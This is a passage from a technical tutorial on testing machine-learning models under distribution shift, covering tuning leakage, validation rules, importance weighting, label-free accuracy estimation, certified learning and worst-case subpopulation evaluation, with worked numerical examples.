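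Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop (±1.0) unexplained. A developer who matches two sets on a noisy measurement should therefore check the match with new measurements that were not used in the selection, because a flaw in the test set can otherwise be mistaken for a weakness in the models.

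A set can also have the right number of examples in each group but the wrong kind within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) made the smallest group in each of three standard datasets differ between training and test. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, the smallest group is blond men. None of them wore glasses in the training set, and all of them did in the test set. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, in the training set and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test set.

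The table gives worst-group accuracy for group DRO, two other methods that use group labels (LISA and PDE), and Jo and colleagues' method, which adds a small Wasserstein ball around each group, with a larger radius for smaller groups.

| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 89.2% | 79.1% |
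| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 90.3% | 84.4% |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

All four methods lost a lot of accuracy on blond men in CelebA. Group DRO's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, and blond men make up less than 1% of it. Glasses are rare among blond men throughout the dataset, so the changed test group is probably small, and the reported variation across three training runs does not include the error from a small test group. A drop of nearly 30 points is still hard to attribute to chance, but the exact ranking of the methods is less certain.

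On Waterbirds, group DRO seemed to improve after the change because three landbird species were mislabelled as waterbirds in the original data, and Jo and colleagues corrected this when they built the changed version. With the same correction to the original data, group DRO scored 94.1% there and 91.7% after the change, a loss of 2.4 points. The figures for LISA and PDE don't include this correction. The large failure of group DRO is therefore specific to CelebA, and how much a change within a group hurts performance depends on what changes.

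If the hold-out contained no blond men with glasses, reweighting it could not have revealed the problem with glasses. The developer has to sample the minority group from the target. It also helps to record attributes that don't define the groups, such as species, device or hospital, and to compare their frequencies in the test set and the target.

### Leakage through tuning

Suppose a developer tries 100 settings that all have a true accuracy of 90% on the worst group, and reports the best test score. If the models make independent errors, that score is on average about 3 points too high when the group has 640 test images, and about 8 points too high when it has 68. Models trained on the same data make many of the same errors, which reduces the bias, but tuning on the test set still favours methods with more settings to try, and robust methods usually have more than ERM. To limit this advantage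 even on validation data, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the constant C at only one penalty strength.

A fresh sample from the target removes this bias, but the method has still been tuned for that target. If a developer chooses a radius on labelled examples from one hospital and then tests on new patients from the same hospital, the score is a fair estimate of performance there. It is not evidence that the method would have worked at a hospital the developer had never sampled. To support that claim, the developer has to choose the settings without any data from the test hospital, for example by tuning on some hospitals and testing on others.

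The definition of the groups can also reveal information about the target. On Waterbirds, training uses the same groups as the test, and so uses advance information that the link between bird and background will break. Sagawa and colleagues tested less accurate groups on CelebA. They replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as an oval face, which made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. The imperfect groups were still useful, although lipstick is a close substitute for gender.

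Developers sometimes also train on validation data. If the validation set is balanced, the method then learns from data that resemble the target, and comparing it with methods that did not is unfair. Jo and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested DFR, a method that retrains a classifier on balanced data. They restricted the retraining to the training set so that all the methods would learn from the same examples.

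### Validation on training-like data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. The paper studies domain generalization, where a model learns from several sources of data, called domains, and has to perform on a new one. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven datasets, nine methods and three selection rules. The rules take validation examples from the training domains, from a held-out training domain, or from the test domain. With careful implementation and tuning, empirical risk minimization (ERM) matched or beat the best results of the time across all the datasets.

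The first rule is common because it needs no extra data. For example, *PGrad*, a 2023 domain generalization paper, held out 20% of each training domain, pooled these examples and used accuracy on them to select a model. The rule works if models that do better on the training distribution also do better on the target.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, 2023) tested this assumption on tables of census and traffic data. They trained 22 methods with 200 settings each and plotted every model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on the target. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in target accuracy explained by a straight-line fit to training-distribution accuracy. The other columns show how far a reference model's accuracy fell and how much of the fall was due to a shift in Y given X.

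| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy | Part due to Y given X | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% | 0.50 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
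| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |

In the first two rows, a developer could choose a model by its performance on held-out training data and expect it to do fairly well on the target. In the last row, this would be little better than picking a model at random. The relation between held-out and target performance is generally weaker when Y given X changes, but the size of that change does not determine how strong the relation is, as the taxi data show.

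*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reaches a more optimistic conclusion for tabular data, that improving accuracy on the training distribution is likely to improve it under shift. Both findings can be true because the relation varies so much from one pair of distributions to another. A developer should not assume that gains will carry over to a new target without some evidence, such as past cases in which the ranking of models stayed the same.

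A developer with data from several domains can leave out each domain in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings that do best on the domains left out. This imitates use in a new domain more closely than a random hold-out does. If a model will be used in a new hospital, its performance on a hospital left out of training is more informative than its performance on new patients from the training hospitals. However, the method assumes that the new hospital differs from the training hospitals about as much as those hospitals differ from each other.

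Jo and colleagues simulated this within a single dataset. To choose the radius for their method, they arranged each group's examples along a line so that similar ones were close together. Among waterbirds, those at one end mostly had long beaks and those at the other mostly had short ones. They held out the top fifth in one split and the bottom fifth in another, trained on the rest each time, and picked the radius with the best accuracy on the minority group across these splits. This procedure uses no target data, but a fifth of 56 birds is only 11, so the choice of radius may be noisy. It also helps only if the real shift resembles a difference within the training data.

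### Validation with target or group labels

Labelled examples from the target are the most direct guide to target performance. Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation set from the target "goes a long way". Examples used for tuning cannot be reused in the final test, so a developer with few target labels has to divide them. With 500 labels, for instance, using 100 for tuning would leave 400 for the test and raise the standard error of a measured accuracy of 90% from 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

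If the developer has no sample of the target but knows which groups matter, group labels can partly substitute for that sample. The developer can select the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out training data, as long as the smallest group has enough examples. Unlabelled inputs from the target can also help, though they do not show directly whether the predictions are right.

Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training if the validation data have neither target examples nor group labels. One rule is based on worst-class accuracy. A class is a label, such as "blond", so this rule needs only the ordinary labels. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy on the test set each rule lost compared with stopping at the best possible moment. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

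| Rule for stopping | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Highest accuracy with classes weighted equally | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

The two rules that account for every class did far better than selecting by overall accuracy. Across the wider experiments, selecting by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy lowered scores by less than 2 points on average. Group labels in the training data mattered more for methods such as group DRO, which need them to define their objective.

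The composition of CelebA helps explain both the rule's success and its limits. Blond people make up about 15% of the validation images, so a model can do badly on them and still have high overall accuracy. Selecting by worst-class accuracy prevents this, which helps blond men as well as blond women. But the blond class contains 2,874 women and only 182 men, so a model that misclassified all the men and none of the women would still have 94% accuracy on the class. The rule therefore protects a small group mainly when models that do badly on that group also do badly on a whole class.

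Waterbirds is a more favourable case, because half of the waterbirds in its validation set are on land. A model that misclassified all of those would have at most 50% accuracy on waterbirds, so the worst-class rule would detect the failure without group labels. A selection rule's success on such a benchmark depends partly on the balanced validation set, which developers would not have if they split their validation data off from the training data.

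Yang and colleagues also kept the tuning effort equal. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, chose the best on validation data and retrained it with three random seeds. A report on a robust model should likewise give the source of the validation labels, the selection rule and the number of settings tried for each method, including ERM.

### Robust and ordinary methods under natural shifts

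Waterbirds is a favourable setting for a robust method because the groups are known, the target is a new mixture of those groups, and the validation set is balanced. Natural shifts usually lack these advantages. An expanded version of the tabular study, by Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong (August 2025), compared 45 methods on 8 datasets and 172 pairs of training and target distributions. It covered 90,000 combinations of method and settings. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Model class and the choice of settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

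In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, slides on an earlier stage of this work, Namkoong describes an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. The type of model mattered most, and ensembles of decision trees did better than linear models and neural networks. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent and could change with the quantity being predicted. DRO was also unreliable when measured by accuracy in the worst state, which is closer to its objective.

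One reason was that the worst-case distributions did not resemble the real targets. Training tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball raised the lowest accuracy among 50 target states but considerably reduced overall target accuracy. A poorly fitting ambiguity set can make a model conservative in this way.

In that analysis, the researchers selected settings by either average or worst performance on validation data and studied the effect of this choice. Namkoong concludes that the validation method "matters a lot". The comparison therefore ranks methods together with their selection rules, and a method that did poorly under one rule might do better under another. The ranking's relevance to a particular developer also depends on where the validation labels come from. If they come from the target, the results show what each method can achieve with good tuning. A developer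 with only training-like data may choose worse settings, and methods that are very sensitive to them will then lose the most. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that DRO methods were sensitive in this way.

The kind of shift also limits the result. In the 2023 version, accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs, and in 87% of these a shift in Y given X caused more than half of the fall. An ambiguity set that allows only the inputs to shift does not cover such changes. The result is a good reason not to expect a generic DRO method to help with tabular data, but it does not contradict the gains on Waterbirds, where the ambiguity set was built around the shift that occurred.

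*When Shift Happens* (2026) offers an explanation for why ERM can match or beat methods designed for new distributions, and why models do better under shift when they use all the available variables, including those that do not cause the outcome. It attributes both empirical findings to hidden confounding, in which variables missing from the data influence the outcome and change between training and target. Variables that do not cause the outcome can still carry some information about the missing ones, so a method that keeps only stable causes may lose accuracy.

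In the census data, models trained to predict income in California were missing a variable for how well people spoke English, which is related to income differently in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added this variable, the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%.

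## Estimating target performance from unlabelled examples

Labels are often the most expensive part of a test set. A hospital considering a model may have thousands of its own scans, but a radiologist has to read each one before anybody can score the model on it. Until then, the developer has labelled examples from P_train but only inputs from P_target. We assume that the training data are clean, so P_train equals P_clean. Whether the developer can estimate the loss on the target depends on how the target's labels relate to the labels in the training data.

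### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, each input has the same label probabilities in both distributions. Let L(x) be the model's average loss over the labels that input x can have. The expected loss on the target is then

$$R_{P_{\text{target}}}(f) = \sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\,L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)]$$

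The middle step multiplies and divides by P_train(x), and the weight w(x) is the ratio P_target(x)/P_train(x). The developer can therefore multiply each held-out loss by its weight and take the average, using the unlabelled target examples only to find the weights.

In the earlier two-group example, A and B make up 95% and 5% of the training data and half each of the target. The weights are 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.526 for A and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for B. Such unequal weights cost precision, and the usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size:

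$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 950 held-out examples of A and 50 of B, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so n_eff is 1,000,000/5,263 ≈ 190. The 1,000 held-out examples therefore give about as precise an estimate as 190 labelled examples from the target. This is a rule of thumb, because the precision also depends on the losses. For model 1, which is 98% accurate on A and 50% on B, the weighted estimate of 74% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A sample of 190 target examples would give a standard error of 3.2 points, and 1,000 would give 1.4.

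When the groups have names, the developer can find the weights by counting the target inputs in each group. For images or long records, developers often train a second classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input an 80% probability of coming from the target, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the simpler option of estimating weights only for slices of the data that affect the model's loss.

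Correct weights are not enough if the labelled examples are a biased selection. *Beyond the Training Distribution* gives an example from intensive care, where the records contain a lab result only if a clinician ordered the test. Clinicians order tests for patients they are worried about, so the labelled patients differ from the rest even within one hospital. An estimate of performance at a new hospital can therefore be wrong if it corrects only for the change of hospital or only for the selective testing.

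### Target regions without training examples

Suppose the target is 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, a new group. The weight for C would be 0.2/0, and the hold-out contains no examples of C to weight. If the developer rescales the remaining weights and computes the average, the result describes only A and B. For model 2, which is 94% accurate on A and 90% on B, it would be 92%. The model's accuracy on the whole target is 0.8 × 92% plus 0.2 times its unknown accuracy on C, so the total could be anywhere from 73.6% to 93.6%. Importance weighting therefore requires that any input that can occur in the target can also occur in the training data.

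A region with very few training examples causes nearly as much trouble. If B made up 0.1% of the training data and half of the target, each example from B would have a weight of 500, and 1,000 held-out examples would have an effective size of about 4. The developer can at least detect such problems by checking how many unlabelled target inputs have no close match in the training data.

### Identical inputs, opposite labels

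Unlabelled data cannot show whether the labelling rule has changed. In the earlier example of swapped cat and dog labels, a classifier that is 90% accurate under the original labels is 10% accurate under the swapped ones. An estimator that uses no target labels has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of them.

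Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the data and the assumptions about the shift together determine the label probabilities of the target inputs. Those probabilities also determine the best possible predictor for the target, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding that predictor.

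They also show that knowing the shift is either label shift or covariate shift is not enough to estimate a model's error from unlabelled examples. In the earlier flu example, a simple model that predicts flu for everyone who coughs has an error of 10.5% when 5% of patients have flu. In the unlabelled records from a new clinic, the share of patients who cough rises from 13.5% to 31%, which either kind of shift could produce. If it is label shift, 30% of patients now have flu, and the model's error is 13%. If it is covariate shift, a coughing patient still has only a 30% chance of flu, and the error is about 23%.

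The problem remains when a model returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study sets that must contain the right label with a chosen probability for every class. They construct two targets with the same inputs but different labels, and prove that any method that uses no target labels and is reliable on both must return needlessly large sets on one of them.

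### A bound with one unmeasurable term

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that separates what the developer can measure from what stays hidden. For error rates and a class F of models, it is

$$R_{P_{\text{target}}}(f) \;\le\; R_{P_{\text{train}}}(f) + d_F + \lambda$$

The second term, d_F, compares how often two models in F disagree on target inputs and on training inputs, and takes the largest difference over all pairs of models. The third term, λ, is the lowest total of training error and target error that any single model in F can reach. Call that model g. The proof has three steps:

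1. If f is wrong on a target example, then either f disagrees with g or g is wrong. The target error of f is therefore at most its disagreement with g on the target plus the target error of g.
2. The disagreement between f and g on the target is at most their disagreement on the training distribution plus d_F.
3. Where f and g disagree on a training example, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement there is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding everything up gives the bound.

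A hold-out set measures the first term. The second, d_F, depends only on inputs, so unlabelled data suffice in principle, although the known algorithms take exponential time even for simple classes. But λ includes an error on the target, and as Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, λ generally can't be estimated without target labels. In the swapped-label example, d_F is zero because the photographs are the same. A prediction that is right under the original labels is wrong under the swapped ones, so λ is 1 and the bound allows any error up to 100%.

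Because λ is hidden, it is also risky to train a model by minimizing the other two terms. A learner can reweight the training data until the inputs look just like the target's, but Stavropoulos points out that this may raise λ by any amount without any visible sign.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace λ with an assumption about one model. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on training inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The critic represents a labelling rule that fits the training data but would give the model a high error on the target. They assume that the true labels are no worse for the model than the critic's labels.

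Suppose the model has a hold-out error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of training inputs and 24% of target inputs. The target error is then at most 5 + 24 − 3 = 26%, plus a sampling margin of 2.7 points for 10,000 examples from each distribution at 95% confidence. The bound held in nearly all of the experiments on image data. However, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so it too concerns the missing labels. The method also needs a strong critic, because a weak one makes the bound too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the losses used to train critics can be inconsistent, which means that even unlimited data may not produce the critic that disagrees most.

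### Estimates from confidence

Most practical methods give an estimate instead of a bound. A classifier usually assigns a probability to each label, and the highest probability is its confidence. If the model is calibrated on the target distribution, its average confidence there equals its accuracy. Developers can calibrate a model on held-out training data, but the calibration often fails on a new distribution, where models tend to be overconfident.

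Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only a cut-off:

1. Measure the model's error on the hold-out, say 10%.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of the held-out examples fall below.
3. Count the target inputs below that level. If they make up 25%, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

ATC assumes that the same cut-off gives the right error rate on the target. Garg and colleagues prove that it does in a simple model with two features, one that determines the label and one that is correlated with it, when only the correlation changes. If the values of the first feature become less spread out in the target, ATC overestimates accuracy.

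In their experiments, ATC's estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.8 points on average on natural variants of ImageNet, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. ATC did much worse on Breeds, a set of benchmarks in which the classes stay the same but the target can contain new subtypes of each class. On Living-17, its average error was 4.2 points with familiar subtypes and 11.4 with new ones. On Nonliving-26, it was 18.3 points with new subtypes.

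Estimates of overall accuracy can also hide failures on rare classes, because using a single calibration for every class often leaves the model overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate each class separately and combine several measures of confidence. This also lets them estimate sensitivity and precision, which matter more than accuracy when few patients are ill. They report a 43% smaller estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks, but the calibration still uses labelled data from the original source.

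### Estimates from agreement

Measuring how often two models disagree requires no labels. The simplest way to estimate a network's error is to train it twice with different random seeds and use the rate at which the two resulting models disagree on unlabelled inputs. This estimate fails when both models make the same mistakes.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more useful pattern among hundreds of neural networks. On many shifts, hold-out accuracy and target accuracy lie close to a straight line, after a transformation Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. The rates of agreement between pairs of networks then lie on nearly the same line. The developer can therefore fit the line without target labels:

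1. Collect several networks, or saved versions of one network from different points in its training.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the hold-out and on the target inputs.
3. Transform these rates and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
4. Estimate each network's target accuracy as Φ(a·Φ⁻¹(hold-out accuracy) + b).

For CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the hold-out, this line gives an estimate of 88.6%, while the line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

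The table shows errors for a refined version, ALine-D, which also uses each network's agreement with the others on the target. The R² column shows how well a line fits the agreement rates. The other columns give the average error in percentage points.

| Target | R² of agreement | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
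| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| Tissue slides from new hospitals (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |

An advantage of this method is that the developer knows not to rely on the estimate if the agreement rates do not lie on a line. But the link between agreement and accuracy is an unproven empirical regularity. Swapping all the target's labels could change the models' accuracy but would leave every agreement rate unchanged. Baek and colleagues also found that the slopes match only for neural networks, so the method does not suit the tree ensembles that did well on tabular data.

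*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to large pretrained models that developers fine-tune for a task. It works if the fine-tuned models differ enough from one another, for example because their final layers start from different random values. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of about 2% of the true accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 but 14% to 15% on corrupted ImageNet photographs, even after excluding shifts where agreement had a weak correlation.

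### How far to trust an estimate

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (June 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues compared the accuracy of such estimates on 18 sets of image shifts. Their method, FRAP, blends the model's predictions with those of CLIP, a model trained on a wide range of images and captions, and scores the original model against the blend. COTT compares the model's predictions with the label frequencies in the training data.

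| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between two networks | 14.9 |
| Importance weighting by confidence | 13.8 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| ATC | 8.5 |
| COTT | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |

No method was best everywhere, and FRAP came first on only 6 of the 18. The rankings can reverse between studies. On handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues found an average error of 3.5 points for ATC and 14.8 for average confidence, while Li, Zhao and colleagues found 13.8 and 2.0. The two groups used different networks, and the later study included networks from early in training. An estimator's published error therefore does not reliably predict its error on a new model.

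Rosenfeld and Garg found that earlier estimators usually make the more dangerous error of overestimating accuracy, and that they overestimate it by more when the true accuracy is lower.

Another weakness of methods that use training label frequencies is that they need those frequencies to stay about the same in the target data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that comparing predictions with these frequencies keeps most errors in the performance estimate below 10 points, even when the detector's predictions drift. However, the assumption of stable frequencies is doubtful if the number of real objects in front of the radar changes.

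Ranking models without labels may be easier than estimating their performance. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals this way. The best rank correlation with their true performance was 0.943, which for six models means that one adjacent pair was swapped. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which models to test first, but even the top model may be too inaccurate to use.

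Sometimes the developer needs a yes-or-no decision more than an accuracy estimate. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses a statistical test to decide whether accuracy on a user's unlabelled data is more than a set margin below accuracy on the original test set. Like the estimates, the test relies on signals from the model's outputs, so it cannot rule out a change in the labelling rule.

### Certifying low error or declining

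Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, developed a theory in which the learner may refuse. A TDS learner (short for the paper's title) receives labelled training examples and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects or accepts and returns a model. In the simplest version, one unknown rule from a class F labels both distributions without error. The learner must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

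- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the model's target error is at most a chosen limit κ.
- **Completeness:** if the target inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could meet the first by always rejecting. The assumption that a single rule in F fits both distributions perfectly excludes the swapped labels. If no rule does, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ plus κ, and Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

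One algorithm looks for inputs whose labels the training data do not determine. Suppose each email has a score between 0 and 1, and the true rule calls it spam above some unknown threshold. In the training data, the highest score of a legitimate email is 0.48 and the lowest score of a spam email is 0.52. The true threshold must lie between them, so all the rules that fit the data agree outside this gap and can be wrong only inside it. If 1% of a large sample of target emails fall in the gap, the algorithm can accept and certify an error of at most about 1%, but if 30% do, it rejects. The certificate holds however else the target differs from the training data.

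With many features, the corresponding rules are halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. The gap method is efficient if the boundary must pass through the centre of the data. Otherwise, the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, because nearly all the training examples may lie on one side. In that case, the learner can compare moments (averages of single features and of products of features) between training and target inputs, and reject if they differ too much. If the moments match, few target inputs can lie far out in any direction, so a model that gives every input the more common label is safe. The combined algorithm runs in time d^{O(log(1/κ))} for d features.

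These results require training inputs with a known, convenient distribution, such as the normal distribution, but assume nothing about the target inputs. They cover halfspaces, decision trees and logical formulas, not neural networks. For some classes, certification is much harder than ordinary learning. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show that efficient TDS learning of halfspaces without assumptions on the training inputs would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. This obstacle does not arise if the learner can query the labels of inputs of its choice before it receives the target inputs. They also show how to turn a learner that rejects whole targets into one that abstains only on individual unfamiliar inputs, which is more useful when most of the target is familiar.

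The completeness condition is weak because it allows the learner to reject after a tiny, harmless shift. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives algorithms that also accept shifts up to a tolerance θ, but this adds 4√θ to the error limit. A tolerance of 0.01 adds 40 percentage points, and a tolerance of 0.0001 adds 4.

Stavropoulos addresses another weakness by tightening the standard guarantee for imperfect rules, which allows a target error of λ plus the lowest training error and a small margin. If there is no shift and the best model has 5% error, λ is 10% and the limit is about 15%. His version requires the returned model to disagree with each model g in F on the target inputs no more often than g errs in training, apart from a small margin. The learner can check this requirement without target labels, and meeting it reduces the limit to λ plus the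 margin, or about 10% in the example. However, λ itself still can't be measured without target labels.

### Spending a small labelled sample

Even a few labelled target examples provide evidence that no quantity of unlabelled data can. Suppose experts label 100 random target inputs and the model is right on 85. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 3.6 points, so the approximate 95% confidence interval is 78% to 92%. An exact binomial calculation gives about 76% to 91%. The developer should discard a label-free estimate of 96%, which is above both intervals. An estimate of 88% is consistent with the sample, but the developer should still report the interval.

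A random sample is the safest choice because its interval requires no assumption about the shift. If the developer already has good evidence about part of the target, dividing the labels between that part and the rest can give a narrower interval. In the example with new group C, the weighted hold-out gave 92% for A and B, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The developer could use 50 labels on C and 50 on the rest of the target.

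Suppose the model is right on 30 of the 50 examples of C, or 60%, with a standard error of 6.9 points. The overall estimate is 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 60 = 85.6%, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{(0.8 \times 2.2)^2 + (0.2 \times 6.9)^2} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval is about 81% to 90%. With 100 random labels and the same accuracy, it would be 79% to 92%. The narrower interval depends on the labelling rule for A and B being unchanged, which the other 50 labels check. If the model is right on about 46 of them, the assumption looks reasonable. If it is right on only 38, the weighted estimate is probably wrong, and the developer should rely on target labels for every group.

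When conditions change gradually, the developer can spread the labelling over time. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) tracks a model's estimated performance through a series of small shifts and requests labels where they would most reduce the uncertainty. Examples chosen this way are not a random sample, so the model's unweighted average performance on them can be misleading. The developer should record each example's chance of selection and weight the example accordingly, or keep a separate random sample for the final figure.

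Guaranteeing reliability for each class requires many more labels. Han and colleagues calculate the minimum number of labelled examples each class needs before a prediction set can have a useful cut-off. For ten classes, with 90% reliability in each and 95% confidence overall, the minimum is 57 per class, or 570 in total if the developer can sample each class separately.

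## Testing when no sample of the target exists

A developer can label target examples only if the target already exists. A company selling a diagnostic model to hospitals that have not yet signed up has no inputs from them, labelled or unlabelled. It can still state a range of possible targets and estimate how badly the finished model could do within that range. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) uses such ranges to choose a model during training. Testing a fixed model is easier, because the tester does not have to solve a min-max problem and can treat the model as a black box.

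### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A medical trial has a similar problem when its volunteers differ from later patients. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the people in a study, and look for the one in which the treatment works worst. They define subpopulations by recorded characteristics, such as age and income, and make the covariate shift assumption that people with the same characteristics respond alike everywhere.

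Suppose a treatment is meant to lower some measure of illness. Its effect varies between kinds of people, following a normal distribution with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The treatment works on average, but among the 90% of people with the least favourable effects, the average effect is about +0.1. In a new population that lacked the other 10%, the treatment would therefore raise the measure on average.

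*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) applies the idea to prediction models. The tester chooses attributes Z, such as age, hospital or length of text, and μ(z) is the model's expected loss on cases with attributes z. The worst-case loss is the average of μ(Z) over the fraction α of cases with the highest μ(Z), known as the conditional value at risk of μ(Z).

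The test's results depend heavily on which attributes Z includes. If Z includes the whole input and the label, the worst subpopulation can consist entirely of the model's errors, and the test then ranks classifiers by their ordinary error rate, as Hu and colleagues showed for DRO. If Z includes only one attribute, the test can miss failures on combinations of attributes. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, a model's error varied significantly across combinations of age and race. Checking age and race separately can hide this variation.

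Nobody observes μ(z) directly, because each case gives only one loss. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the worst case in stages. With two halves of the data, the procedure is:

1. Divide the labelled test cases into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a second model μ̂(z) that predicts the first model's loss from the attributes.
3. Find the cut-off q̂ that separates the share α of cases with the highest predicted losses.
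4. On the second half, average the highest share α of the predicted losses.
5. Correct this average by comparing actual with predicted losses for the cases at or above the cut-off.
6. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

If the second half has m cases with losses ℓᵢ, steps 4 and 5 give

$$\hat W_\alpha = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\mu) + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i:\ \hat\mu(z_i)\ge \hat q}\big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(z_i)\big)$$

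Suppose the attribute is age and the second half has 500 patients, 100 in each of five age bands.

| Age | Predicted error | Actual errors among 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4% | 4 |
| 30 to 44 | 5% | 6 |
| 45 to 59 | 8% | 9 |
| 60 to 74 | 15% | 20 |
| 75 and over | 30% | 36 |

With α = 0.4, the worst subpopulation is everyone aged 60 or over. The second model predicted 45 errors among these 200 patients, an average predicted error of 22.5%. There were 56 errors, so the correction is (56 − 45)/(0.4 × 500) = 5.5 percentage points. This raises the estimate to 28%, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. The error over all 500 patients is 15%.

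Here the corrected estimate is the actual error rate among the 200 patients. The first half of the data determines which patients to count, and the second half measures the error on them. Using the same patients for both would tend to select groups whose error was high by chance, which would make the estimate too high. If the second model selects the wrong group, the estimate tends to be too low, because no group of that size has a higher expected loss than the worst one. Li and colleagues prove that the usual confidence intervals become accurate in large samples even if the second model learns fairly slowly.

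Repeating the calculation for other values of α gives a curve:

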